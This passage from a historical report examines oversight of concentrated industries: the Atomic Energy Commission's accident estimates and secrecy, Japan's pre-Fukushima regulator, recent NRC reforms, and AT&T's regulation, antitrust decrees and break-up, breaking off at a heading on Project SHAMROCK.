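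While Congress considered the bill, the committee asked the AEC to estimate the damage an accident might do. Brookhaven National Laboratory produced the estimate in 1957 under the title WASH-740. The scientists imagined a reactor that lost its cooling water, and whose emergency cooling and containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, both failed. They estimated that this could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Wellock (2021) reports the same figures in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* adds an estimate of 43,000 injuries.

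The act provided $500 million of government cover on top of the private $60 million and limited total liability to the sum of the two. The AEC had at first opposed any fixed limit, because nobody could estimate the damage reliably. Anderson picked the figure rather arbitrarily to avoid giving the industry a blank cheque. Set against Brookhaven's worst case, the cover comes to

$$\frac{\$560\text{ million}}{\$7{,}000\text{ million}} = 8\%.$$

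Property owners might therefore have recovered eight cents on the dollar, and less once the injured and bereaved had claimed their share. For anything more they would have had to ask Congress, which the act allowed to vote further payments. A cap like this gives a company less reason to be careful, because the company will never pay for all the damage from the worst accident it could cause. But even without the cap, a bankrupt utility with $60 million of insurance could not have paid $7 billion. Victims were therefore probably better off with the act, provided that the reactors would have been built anyway, though the industry's own testimony suggests that many would not have been.

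The AEC responded to the frightening figures by basing its safety case on the claim that such an accident was extremely unlikely. A poll of experts put the chance at roughly one in a million per reactor per year, though the agency admitted that nobody knew the true figure or ever would. If the experts were right, the expected property damage was \$7 billion divided by a million, or \$7,000 per reactor per year, which any utility could afford.

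In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update to WASH-740. Nuclear officials were eager to refute the report, which critics of nuclear power liked to quote, but the new results were worse because companies were planning bigger reactors that would contain more radioactive material. The revised worst case was 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal. Price–Anderson's $560 million would have covered just over 3 per cent of that damage.

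The AEC also hired a firm, Planning Research Corporation, to calculate the probability from the few years of operating records available. The firm could conclude only that the rate of major accidents was no higher than one per 500 years of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors running, that could mean two a year. This upper limit was 2,000 times the experts' 1957 guess. It would raise the expected damage per reactor from \$7,000 a year to as much as \$14 million, on the unrealistic assumption that every major accident would be as bad as WASH-740's worst case. A second method, part calculation and part judgement, gave odds between one in a hundred million and one in ten quadrillion. The regulatory staff decided that all these estimates were useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

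Writers disagree about whether this was a cover-up. WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, says it was one that lasted eight years, until the Union of Concerned Scientists obtained the document through a Freedom of Information request in 1973. Wellock maintains that the update was unreleased but "not secret". Opponents of nuclear power did know it existed, since they asked the AEC for it, but the AEC refused, so the public couldn't learn from it how many people might die. The AEC did have an honest reason to hesitate, because readers can't tell how worried to be about a worst case without a credible estimate of its probability. But it could have released the figures and explained that problem, as it had in 1957. The Joint Committee had asked for the update and was entitled to see it, yet its oversight did nothing to make the results public.

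### Courts, rival committees and the end of the AEC

By 1966 experts had realised that reactors had become so large that a melted core might break through the containment building. Safety now depended mainly on the emergency cooling system, which would pump water onto the core if the normal supply failed. The AEC had planned a test reactor to study such failures, but it diverted money from that and other safety projects to the fast breeder, which it regarded as a national priority.

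In late 1970 and early 1971, AEC researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real one. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 per cent of it escaped through the same break that had drained the model. The tests showed that the AEC's methods of predicting how real cooling systems would behave were unreliable, though they did not prove that those systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways. Walker and Wellock report that the agency tried to keep the results from becoming public and even withheld information from the Joint Committee. The committee had a legal right to be fully informed, but it had no laboratory of its own and depended on the agency's honesty.

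By this time the AEC faced forums it could not manage so easily. The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC complied as narrowly as it could. It would rely on other agencies' assessments, and its licensing boards would consider environmental questions only if somebody at the hearing raised them. Environmental groups sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. On 23 July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the AEC, saying that the agency's reading of the law made "a mockery of the Act".

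James Schlesinger, whom Nixon had just appointed as chairman of the AEC, persuaded his colleagues not to appeal the ruling. In October he told an industry meeting not to expect the AEC to fight the industry's political and commercial battles. The utilities protested because they expected long delays to plants that were nearly ready. The judges had applied a new statute that covered every federal agency, in a case brought by plaintiffs who had no stake in the industry's growth. No court had gained access to secret weapons data or ordered the AEC to stop promoting nuclear power.

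The AEC then opened hearings on emergency cooling in January 1972, hoping to settle the technical arguments for all plants at once and avoid a fight over each licence. The hearings took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages. Opponents accused the agency of silencing a staff member who disagreed with its position, and newspapers reported that its own experts were divided. The final rule made only small but important changes to the earlier requirements. The hearings had a larger effect by letting outsiders hear disagreements that the AEC had previously kept among its staff.

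Competition also changed the Joint Committee's behaviour. When Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked for the unpublished 1965 accident update, the AEC refused but promised him a completely new study, on which its overworked staff made no progress. In 1971 Saul Levine, an AEC employee on loan to the Joint Committee, suggested that the committee regain the initiative by requesting much the same study itself. It did so, and its staff pressed the agency to proceed. The resulting *Reactor Safety Study* employed nearly 60 experts and estimated the probability of accidents as well as their effects. Critics attacked its methods severely in 1975, though specialists later came to value it. Nobody on the committee had forced the issue in the six years after the update, but the committee acted within months once other politicians threatened to take over its subject.

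Critics increasingly blamed the dual mandate, which one compared to letting a fox guard a henhouse. Environmentalists helped break up the AEC, but so did Nixon. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, he asked Congress for a separate agency that could concentrate on licensing reactors, presumably faster. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to another agency. Other House committees gained powers over civilian nuclear energy the same year, and in 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the Joint Committee a "huckster" for the industry. Congress abolished the committee on 5 August 1977.

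Some failures of these years came from understaffing, which would have been a problem even for a separate agency without the dual mandate. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent.

### How the issue escaped

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones used nuclear power to explain how a closed arrangement of this kind can collapse after decades of stability. Their article "Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems" (1991) examines how policy images interact with venues. A policy image is how people generally understand an issue. Nuclear power, for example, could mean cheap electricity and scientific progress, or danger and waste. A venue is an institution with authority to decide on the issue.

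A favourable image helps a friendly venue keep control, since few politicians demand a say over something that seems to be going well. Once the image worsens, other committees, courts and state governments have a reason to claim authority over part of the subject. They call different witnesses, which produces more critical news, and the image gets worse again. These small changes can build on one another until the old monopoly collapses quite quickly.

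To test this, they needed measurements covering several decades. *Studying Policy Dynamics*, by Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson, describes how they used public records of congressional hearings and the *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature*, an index of American magazines. The hearings showed which committees were paying attention, and the article titles showed whether coverage was favourable. For nuclear power, both series moved as the theory predicts. Early coverage was mostly favourable and early hearings were mostly friendly. Around the end of the 1960s, critical articles began to outnumber favourable ones, and during the 1970s hearings became more frequent and more hostile, and many more committees held them.

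The pattern agrees with historians' separate accounts, but its causes remain uncertain. Trust in American government fell sharply during the Vietnam War, while the environmental movement grew. The researchers later studied nine issues, including pesticides and smoking, and found that both of those industries also lost friendly arrangements in Washington. Perhaps small groups were losing exclusive control of policy across American politics in this period, and the Joint Committee would have lost its monopoly even if the AEC had behaved well. Hearings are also a measure of attention, and twenty committees may question an agency without anyone being responsible for checking its answers. The Joint Committee at least knew the subject.

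### Japan's safety agency

If the dual mandate weakens regulation, it should also do so in countries that never had an AEC or a Joint Committee, and Japan is a useful test. From 2001 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency regulated Japan's reactors. The agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which was responsible for promoting nuclear power.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off nearly all its electricity, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan. The commission interviewed more than 1,000 people. Its July 2012 report called the accident man-made and attributed it to collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO).

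The commission found that regulators and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami as high as the plant's site could cause a total loss of power, but the regulators did not make the company act. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American NRC told American plants to prepare for the loss of large parts of their equipment. Japan's safety agency learned of these measures but never passed them on to the operators. The commission thought these measures might have prevented the accident. It also found that the operators had used their expertise and close relations with officials to delay or weaken new rules, which is a clear case of regulatory capture.

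The commission treated the agency's position inside the ministry as something that made a bad situation worse, not as the cause of the disaster. In his foreword to the English version, Kurokawa put much of the blame on Japanese habits of obedience and reluctance to question authority. Several commentators objected that blaming a culture excuses individuals. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and answered to the same regulator, but it shut down safely. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it on higher ground. Because the regulator was weak, safety depended on each company's judgement, and Tohoku Electric's was much better than TEPCO's.

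In September 2012 Japan moved regulation to a new Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the economy ministry. In November 2024 the authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was the first refusal of its kind under the stricter rules. Japan made the change just after a nuclear disaster, so the new structure cannot fully explain the change in the regulator's behaviour.

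### Would Congress want the committee back?

The Joint Committee's reputation recovered after Congress abolished it. In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of the intelligence agencies "dysfunctional". It proposed that Congress create either a joint committee modeled on the one for atomic energy or a single committee in each chamber with power over both policy and money. Intelligence agencies have many secrets, and a small committee with expert staff and undivided responsibility might control them better than several competing committees could.

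The Congressional Research Service neither endorsed nor rejected the idea, but some of its observations weaken the case for it. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1983 that the kind of veto the old committee used was unconstitutional. The committee had never operated while different parties controlled the House and the Senate. In the 1950s few other members of Congress knew or cared much about atomic energy, so they deferred to the committee's eighteen members, but members in 2004 were unlikely to defer on terrorism. A single small panel might also become too friendly with the agencies it watched.

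The legal right to be "fully and currently informed" was not enough to make a committee powerful. Congress gave both intelligence committees this right when it created them in the 1970s, and the 9/11 Commission still thought that their oversight had failed. The Joint Committee already had the right from 1947 to 1949, when it was fairly passive. It became powerful later because its members stayed for years, worked hard at the subject and mostly agreed on what they wanted. Their agreement is hard to separate from the committee's main weakness, since their shared goal was the growth of nuclear power. Congress passed some reforms in 2004 but did not adopt the Joint Committee as a model.

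### The complaint that regulation became too strict

The regulator did not gain trust quickly after it was separated from the promoter. In March 1979, four years after the NRC began work, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the information and passed it on. Campaigners were still complaining of lax regulation in 1996, when the Project On Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that plants had not carried out, although the NRC had listed some of the underlying issues as "resolved" as early as 1978.

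The nuclear industry complained that the regulator had become so cautious that hardly anybody could build a reactor. This is a serious argument, because delay also harms people. If a utility burns coal for ten more years while it waits for a reactor licence, the smoke may shorten many lives, and no investigator will trace those deaths to the regulator. An agency that takes the blame for accidents, but not for plants that nobody builds, has a reason to ask for another study before it approves a plant.

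The dates do not fit this argument very well. Utilities were already complaining in the 1960s, when the AEC was supposed to be promoting them, and one executive compared its licensing process to the Spanish Inquisition. The average wait for a construction permit grew from about a year in 1965 to more than eighteen months by 1970. The NRC also kept licensing reactors after Three Mile Island. Between 1980 and 1989 it allowed more than 40 to run at full power, most of which had received construction permits in the mid-1970s. But American utilities ordered no new reactors after 1978 until 2008, when Georgia Power contracted for two at its Vogtle plant. When the gap began, electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had expected and construction costs were rising. Stricter rules accounted for part of those costs, but economists still disagree about how much.

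Politicians of both parties have accepted much of the industry's case. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. President Trump went much further on 23 May 2025 with an executive order to reform the agency. According to the order, companies had completed 133 reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two authorised since then had entered commercial operation. The order also objected that the NRC rewards slow work by charging applicants by the hour.

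The order gave the NRC at most eighteen months to decide on an application for a new reactor. It directed the agency to reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk of cancer, and to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. It also cut the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel whose doubts about the Michigan reactor caused the 1956 dispute, to the legal minimum. These changes do not formally restore the dual mandate, because the Department of Energy is still the agency that promotes nuclear power. But a regulator that must count the industry's growth as a benefit and meet a deadline for each decision faces some of the same pressures as the AEC did.

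In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the NRC's five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said that the president had given no cause. Another, Annie Caputo, resigned that summer. The AEC's conflict of interest came from its statute and from a congressional committee that wanted reactors built quickly, whereas the NRC's commissioners now have to consider whether they will lose their jobs over a decision that displeases the White House. The order requires them to issue the final rewritten safety rules by November 2026.

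## AT&T as a regulated telephone monopoly

By 1939 American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) held 83 per cent of American telephones and 98 per cent of the long-distance wire, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. But it never had the Atomic Energy Commission's legal power to keep secrets, and it had to publish its prices, keep its accounts in a form that officials prescribed, and justify both to public commissions. No historical example better supports the view that concentrated control makes oversight easier.

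AT&T headed a group of companies known as the Bell System. Regional operating companies ran the local exchanges, AT&T's Long Lines division carried calls between them, Western Electric made the equipment, and Bell Laboratories did the research. A regulatory commission could question one management about nearly the whole telephone service, but that management could also move costs and profits between parts of the group.

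### Competition, and the letter that helped to end it

Patents protected Bell from competition until 30 January 1894, when the second of its two basic patents expired. About 6,000 independent companies then started up, mostly in towns that Bell had never wired, and by 1907 they owned about half the country's telephones. The number of telephones in the country had by then grown from under 300,000 to about six million.

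For most of this period, no federal law required telephone companies to publish their prices, open their books or connect calls from a rival's customers. Hundreds of towns had two systems that did not connect, so a shopkeeper who wanted to hear from every customer had to rent two telephones. But dissatisfied subscribers in these towns could switch to the other company without waiting for a commission to act, so bad service lost a company money even though it never had to explain itself to anyone. Politicians also had some power over the companies. *Telephomania* (2014), a study of early telephone exchanges in American cities, lists hostile rate legislation among the most daunting problems managers faced, along with getting permission to run their lines.

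Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, campaigned for a single national system. He told shareholders in a 1910 annual report that rival exchanges duplicated wires and switchboards while pursuing the same customers, and that one regulated company could serve them with less investment. His argument was that telephone service is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve at lower cost than two or more. Vail accepted regulation in return for an end to competition. Meanwhile, he bought independent companies and refused to connect many of those that remained.

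The federal government sued AT&T under the antitrust laws in 1913, while Congress considered nationalising the long-distance network. AT&T settled on 19 December, when its vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, wrote to the attorney general. In the letter, later called the Kingsbury Commitment, AT&T promised to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, to stop buying competing telephone companies if the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) objected, and to let independent exchanges use its long-distance lines.

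*100th Anniversary of the Kingsbury Commitment* describes the letter as one of the first federal actions to recognise that competing networks need to connect, but the connection it offered was very limited. The terms applied only to exchanges more than fifty miles apart, and the independent's customer paid ten cents extra per call. Bell subscribers could not use the arrangement to call independent exchanges. The Justice Department loosened the limit on purchases in 1914 and 1917. In 1921 Congress gave the ICC the power to decide on purchases, and it approved 271 of the 274 that came before it up to 1934.

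### The duties that came with the monopoly

Customers who could no longer switch telephone companies needed someone to act for them. Wisconsin gave a state commission power over telephone companies in 1907, and most other states took similar steps over roughly the next fifteen years. The commissions reviewed local prices and heard complaints about service. Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission authority over interstate calls in 1910 but very little money to use it. A 1934 congressional inquiry called federal telephone regulation "nominal" for that reason, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC and AT&T Regulation*.

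The Communications Act of 1934 moved this authority to a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). A telephone company now needed the FCC's permission to build or abandon interstate lines. It had to file its prices publicly, charge reasonable rates, serve customers without unfair discrimination and connect with other carriers on reasonable request. It also had to follow the FCC's accounting rules and answer complaints. The Act made the FCC a forum in Bovens's sense, with the power to change the company's prices. But these duties concerned telephone service and did little to expose other conduct, such as secret help to intelligence agencies.

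AT&T's president, Walter Gifford, objected to provisions in the original bill that would have let the FCC cancel the company's contracts, approve every sale between the parent and its subsidiaries, and require competitive bids for equipment. Congress left the most contentious questions, including dealings within the Bell System, for the new agency to investigate.

The public did get a widely available service. The share of American households with a telephone rose from under 40 per cent in 1940 to about 90 per cent by 1970. Regulators helped by letting AT&T use income from long-distance and business calls to keep home telephones cheap. Household incomes also rose substantially in those years, so the bargain was not the only cause of the growth.

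### How a commission set prices

Under rate-of-return regulation, a commission first works out how much money the company may collect in a year, and then approves prices that should bring in about that amount. The allowed revenue is

$$R = O + D + T + (s \times B)$$

where O is operating costs such as wages and repairs, D is depreciation (the year's share of the cost of equipment that is wearing out), T is taxes, s is the allowed rate of return and B is the rate base. The rate base is the value of the plant on which investors may earn a return.

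Suppose a telephone company spends $500 million a year on operations, $80 million on depreciation and $60 million on taxes. Its rate base is $1,000 million, and the commission allows a return of 8 per cent, or $80 million. The company may collect $720 million. If it has six million telephones, the average bill is $120 a year, or $10 a month.

The commission has to check every part of this. It can refuse to count a cost it considers wasteful, and shareholders then bear that cost. It also has to decide what the plant is worth and what return investors need. *The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a lecture note, points out that the pure form of this regulation treats costs as observable and outside the company's control. In practice, the company chooses many of its costs and keeps the records of all of them.

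In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed why a company might choose the wrong costs. If investors would be satisfied with a return of c, but the commission allows s, the company earns an extra profit of

$$(s - c) \times B.$$

If the allowed return is 8 per cent and the cost of capital is 6 per cent, each additional $100 million of approved plant earns investors $8 million a year, $2 million more than they would have accepted. That extra profit continues for as long as the plant stays in the rate base at that value. Wages bring no such profit, because the company only recovers what it spends on them.

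The company can therefore gain by choosing the more expensive of two ways to do a job. For example, it might be able to handle growing traffic either by hiring operators for $9 million a year or by buying a $100 million automatic switch. The switch actually costs $11 million a year, including $6 million for capital and $5 million for depreciation. Operators are cheaper, but the company earns nothing extra by hiring them. If it buys the switch, customers pay $13 million a year instead of $9 million. Of the additional $4 million, $2 million is waste and $2 million is profit.

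Averch and Johnson, who had the telephone and telegraph business in mind, also noticed that a regulated company might enter a competitive market and sell below cost there. The equipment it used in that market would enlarge its rate base and let it earn more from its captive customers. Its competitors, having no captive customers, could not recover their losses this way.

All of this depends on the commission allowing a rate of return above the cost of capital, a condition that Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Averch-Johnson Effect (AJ Effect)* also stresses. If the two rates are equal, extra plant adds no profit, and if the allowed rate is lower, the company would rather build too little. The commission can also refuse to approve plant that it recognises as unnecessary.

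Economists have disagreed about whether companies behave this way. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987) cites four studies from the 1970s, by Courville, Spann, Petersen and Cowing, which found that electric utilities used too much capital. *Has the Averch-Johnson Effect Been Empirically Verified?*, which Caltech put online in 2017, examined three studies that claimed to confirm the effect in the same industry. It then reworked the method of an earlier study and found no evidence of a bias towards capital.

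Such tests are difficult because nobody can directly observe how much capital an efficient company would have used or exactly what return its investors required. They are also complicated because commissions did not reset prices every year. The economist Paul Joskow argued that commissions mostly tried to avoid price increases and left a profitable company alone if it did not ask for one. Such a company keeps whatever it saves between reviews, which gives it a reason to avoid waste. The researchers chose electric utilities because there were many to compare, while the United States had only one Bell System. AT&T had an incentive to build unnecessary plant whenever its allowed return was above its cost of capital, but these studies cannot show how much it built as a result.

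### What the FCC found in the books

State commissions had trouble applying the formula to a Bell company because so much of its spending went to Western Electric. The price of a Western Electric switch went into the local company's rate base, and customers paid a return on it for years. The Bell System therefore profited from an overcharge twice, first when Western Electric sold the switch and again when the local company earned its return. In 1930, in a dispute over Chicago telephone rates, the Supreme Court required a lower court to examine Western Electric's profits on its sales to the Illinois company. Few state commissions could investigate the profits of a manufacturer outside their borders.

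Congress ordered the FCC to investigate AT&T in 1935. Commissioner Paul Walker led the inquiry and sent Congress a proposed report of 1,100 pages in 1938. Time's *Business Faults Found* described it as the most drastic report of its kind that Congress had ever received. Walker argued that telephone rates could fall by 25 per cent without reducing the company's net earnings. He proposed that the FCC regulate Western Electric as a public utility and have power to approve or reject all of the Bell System's main policies.

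One of Walker's complaints was about depreciation. Suppose a company buys $1,000 million of plant and has already recovered $300 million through depreciation charges. Its investors now have $700 million at stake, and an 8 per cent return on that is $56 million. If the commission forgets to subtract the $300 million, customers pay a return of $80 million instead. Walker said such mistakes had let the Bell System earn a return on far more than its owners had invested. He also said that Bell counted its profits as a single company but acted as separate companies when a state tried to regulate it.

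Gifford replied that the investigation had been "one-sided from start to finish". Walker had not let AT&T cross-examine witnesses, call its own or put its written corrections in the record. This was a serious fault, because it meant nobody had properly tested the 25 per cent figure before Walker published it.

The full commission issued its own, milder report on 13 June 1939. History of Computer Communications calls it a dud because it led to no legislation and the approach of war drew the public's attention elsewhere. The FCC (1939) was more positive, crediting the inquiry with rate cuts that had saved subscribers more than $30 million. Both assessments can be right, since the savings came to about 3 per cent of one year's Bell System revenue of roughly $1 billion, well short of the cut that Walker wanted.

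AT&T was as dominant in 1939 as it had been in 1934, but an investigation with money and a staff had obtained information that state commissions had sought for years. This supports the view that accountability depends more on institutions than on the number of companies. Having only one large company to study probably also helped the investigators. The improvement did not last. For the next 25 years, the FCC settled interstate rates mainly through private talks with AT&T, and it did not open a full formal inquiry into them until 1965.

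### A plastic cup and a two-way radio

AT&T also decided what its customers could attach to their telephones. In the price list it filed with the FCC, it banned any device that the telephone company had not supplied, and the FCC enforced the ban for decades.

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that other people in the room could not overhear a call. It had no electrical connection to the line. Its maker complained to the FCC in 1948 that AT&T was threatening to cut off customers who used it. The FCC did not rule until December 1955, when it agreed with AT&T that the device harmed telephone service because it made voices harder to understand. A federal appeals court overturned the decision in November 1956. The judges noted that a caller could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and held that subscribers had a right to use their telephones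 in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

AT&T interpreted the ruling narrowly. Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, was by then selling the Carterfone, a cradle that passed sound between a telephone handset and a two-way radio so that someone on a ranch or an oil rig could join a call. He sold about 3,500 between 1959 and 1966. AT&T told customers that the device broke its rules, Carter sued, and the court sent the question to the FCC. In June 1968 the FCC ruled that the ban was unreasonable and had been unlawful from the start.

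The company's argument for the ban had some merit. A badly made device could send dangerous voltages down the line or disturb other people's calls, and AT&T would get the blame. After the Carterfone ruling, AT&T allowed other firms' equipment to connect electrically only through a protective unit, which customers had to rent from the telephone company. In 1975 the FCC adopted simpler rules that let manufacturers register equipment that met technical standards and let customers plug it in directly. The courts upheld these rules in 1977, almost 29 years after the Hush-A-Phone complaint.

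The FCC had ample legal authority, but it lacked engineers who could challenge AT&T's claims about what would damage the network. This concentration of knowledge weakened the FCC's oversight. Secrecy does not explain the delay, because AT&T had published the ban and everyone knew who had imposed it. Small manufacturers with something to sell, and judges who did not work with AT&T every year, overcame AT&T's advantage.

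### The 1956 decree

The Justice Department had meanwhile sued on 14 January 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T and divide Western Electric into three competing companies. Holmes Baldridge, the lawyer behind the complaint, had worked on Walker's telephone investigation at the FCC, so the suit continued some of that inquiry's work.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Department of Defense intervened in the antitrust case against AT&T. The department depended on Bell Laboratories for military research, and the Bell System ran Sandia, one of the main nuclear weapons laboratories. With the department's support, AT&T got the case frozen in 1952 because of the Korean War. The defence secretary later wrote that separating Western Electric from AT&T would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The attorney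 general, Herbert Brownell, asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it no real injury.

AT&T and the government settled the case on 24 January 1956 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of any business other than telecommunications and license its existing patents without charge, with an exception for three large companies that already had licensing agreements. A House subcommittee concluded in 1959 that the decree was "devoid of merit". Stanley Barnes, who had helped settle the case, told the subcommittee that keeping Bell within a regulated industry was enough to prevent excessive prices.

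The decree gave free access to 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of unexpired US patents. To find out whether this helped other inventors, Watzinger and colleagues counted how often later patents cited Bell's. They matched 4,533 Bell patents from before 1949 with 70,180 of other owners' patents that had the same publication year, technical field and number of earlier citations. Until 1954 other companies cited both groups about equally often. In 1955, after AT&T had offered to license its patents, they began to cite Bell's patents more often than the others, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

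Citations to the Bell patents rose by 17 per cent over the first five years. They rose by 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors, but by about 6 per cent among large, old companies. Citations are an imperfect measure because patent examiners add some of them, but given the timing, chance is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

The additional inventions came from outside the telephone equipment industry, the one the government had sued over. Within that industry, the study found no increase in inventions that built on Bell's patents. A rival could now legally copy a Bell switch, but the Bell operating companies would still buy their switches from Western Electric. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion in the published version, describing the gain as lasting but confined to other markets. The decree had real consequences for AT&T and considerably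 benefited the country, but it left the conduct in the complaint largely unchanged.

### The 1974 suit and the break-up

New competitors appeared in long-distance service too. In 1969 the FCC let a small company, MCI, offer private business lines between Chicago and St. Louis by microwave radio. MCI still needed Bell's local lines to reach its customers, and soon complained that Bell was obstructing it.

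On 20 November 1974 the Justice Department sued again. It accused Bell of refusing to connect rival long-distance companies and other firms' equipment, and of buying most of its own equipment from Western Electric. The trial began in 1981. The Department of Defense again pressed for a settlement, as did others in the Reagan administration, but this time the head of the antitrust division, William Baxter, insisted on separation.

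Baxter thought rate regulation gave Bell a motive to exclude rivals. Commissions limited what the operating companies could charge for local calls, so Bell could not earn the full profit from controlling the only wire into each home. But it could use that control to win business for Western Electric and Long Lines, whose profits regulators found harder to limit. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, consider the motive debatable, because the FCC was supposed to prevent such conduct. If Baxter was right, regulating Bell's local prices encouraged it to abuse its power in markets where it was less accountable.

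AT&T agreed to a new decree on 8 January 1982. On 1 January 1984 it gave up its local operating companies, which became seven independent regional companies known as the Baby Bells. They had to give every long-distance company equal access to their lines and could not manufacture equipment. The decree thus imposed structural separation, which bars the owner of an essential facility from competing with those who depend on it. AT&T kept long distance, Western Electric and most of Bell Laboratories, and could now enter the computer business.

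Local telephone service remained a monopoly after the break-up. Each Baby Bell had its own region, so a household in Chicago had the same number of local companies to choose from as before and still relied on the state commission. The national Herfindahl–Hirschman index is misleading here because it ignores these regional boundaries. Before the break-up, Bell's 85 per cent share of local service gave an index of at least 7,225. Seven equal successors would have reduced Bell's contribution to about 1,030, which suggests a competitive market. Long-distance prices fell after 1984 and local charges rose, partly because long-distance callers no longer paid as much towards the cost of local lines. AT&T had warned of this, though the share of households with a telephone did not fall.

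The break-up led the local companies to buy less of their equipment from Western Electric, whose share fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986. To see how invention changed, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patenting by American inventors in 232 groups of technologies, in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974, with patenting in 6,144 related groups where Bell had been less active. They used 1981 as the base year. The two sets had followed similar paths through the 1970s. After the break-up was announced, patenting in Bell's fields rose by 19 per cent relative to the others, or about 1,065 patents a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 7 to 31 per cent, so the direction of the change is much better established than its size.

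Many people had feared that the breakup would harm Bell Laboratories. To estimate what Bell would have done if it had stayed together, the study built a comparison company from the patent records of IBM (49 per cent), Kodak (40 per cent) and General Electric (11 per cent). Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this comparison company, a shortfall equal to 24 per cent of Bell's earlier average, but they produced more of the heavily cited ones. The government dropped its antitrust suit against IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement. If that encouraged IBM to patent more, the method exaggerates Bell's decline.

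Other things changed in the early 1980s, including the patent courts and the rules on software patents. Without software and data patents, the overall increase was still 16 per cent, and spending on research in telecommunications rose relative to similar industries. These checks make the break-up a likely cause, although it happened only once. They also suggest that the monopoly had deprived the public of inventions that no commission could have noticed, even by reviewing every price. In 1934 a Bell engineer, Clarence Hickman, built an answering machine, which the company kept secret because it feared that people would telephone less if they might be recorded.

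### The 1996 Act

Congress tried to bring competition to local telephone service with the Telecommunications Act, which President Clinton signed on 8 February 1996. Local companies had to let new rivals connect to their networks, lease parts of them, and resell their services. In return, a Baby Bell could enter the long-distance market in its own region once it showed the FCC that its local network was open to competitors. Cable and telephone companies could also enter each other's businesses.

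The leasing rules required the FCC and the states to set prices for thousands of network parts, and the local companies had an incentive to dispute each one. Prices that were too low would deter investment in new lines, while prices that were too high would drive out rivals. The FCC carried out more than 100 rule-makings and other actions to apply the Act, according to Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), a commentary that recommends similar access rules for AI. The local companies fought the leasing rules in court for years. After a federal appeals court struck down key parts of the rules in 2004, the FCC withdrew much of what remained, and most of the rivals that had relied on leased networks left the home telephone market.

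The Baby Bells had meanwhile begun to merge. One of them, SBC, bought two of the others, then bought the old AT&T in 2005 and took its name, and bought BellSouth the following year. Two more had become Verizon, which bought MCI in 2006, and the last of the seven now belongs to Lumen. Brookings concludes from this history that "scale won".

Unlike the old AT&T, the new one competes with cable companies for home connections and with other national networks for mobile service. Much of that competition came from cable and radio networks whose owners did not need to lease a Baby Bell's wires. Many state legislatures have since relaxed or ended their commissions' control over telephone prices, on the grounds that customers can now switch companies. In those states, rural customers with only one good connection have no good alternative and little protection from the commission.

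## Secret cooperation between communications companies and the state

When a few companies carry most of a country's messages, a government can get access to most of those messages through a few private agreements. Officials need to persuade only a handful of executives, who need to tell only the employees who copy the messages. Customers notice nothing because their service and its price stay the same. Legislators find out only if the intelligence agency briefs them or somebody talks to a newspaper.

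Two large American arrangements of this kind later became public. One began with telegraph companies in 1945 and the other with telephone and internet carriers in 2001.

### Project SHAMROCK

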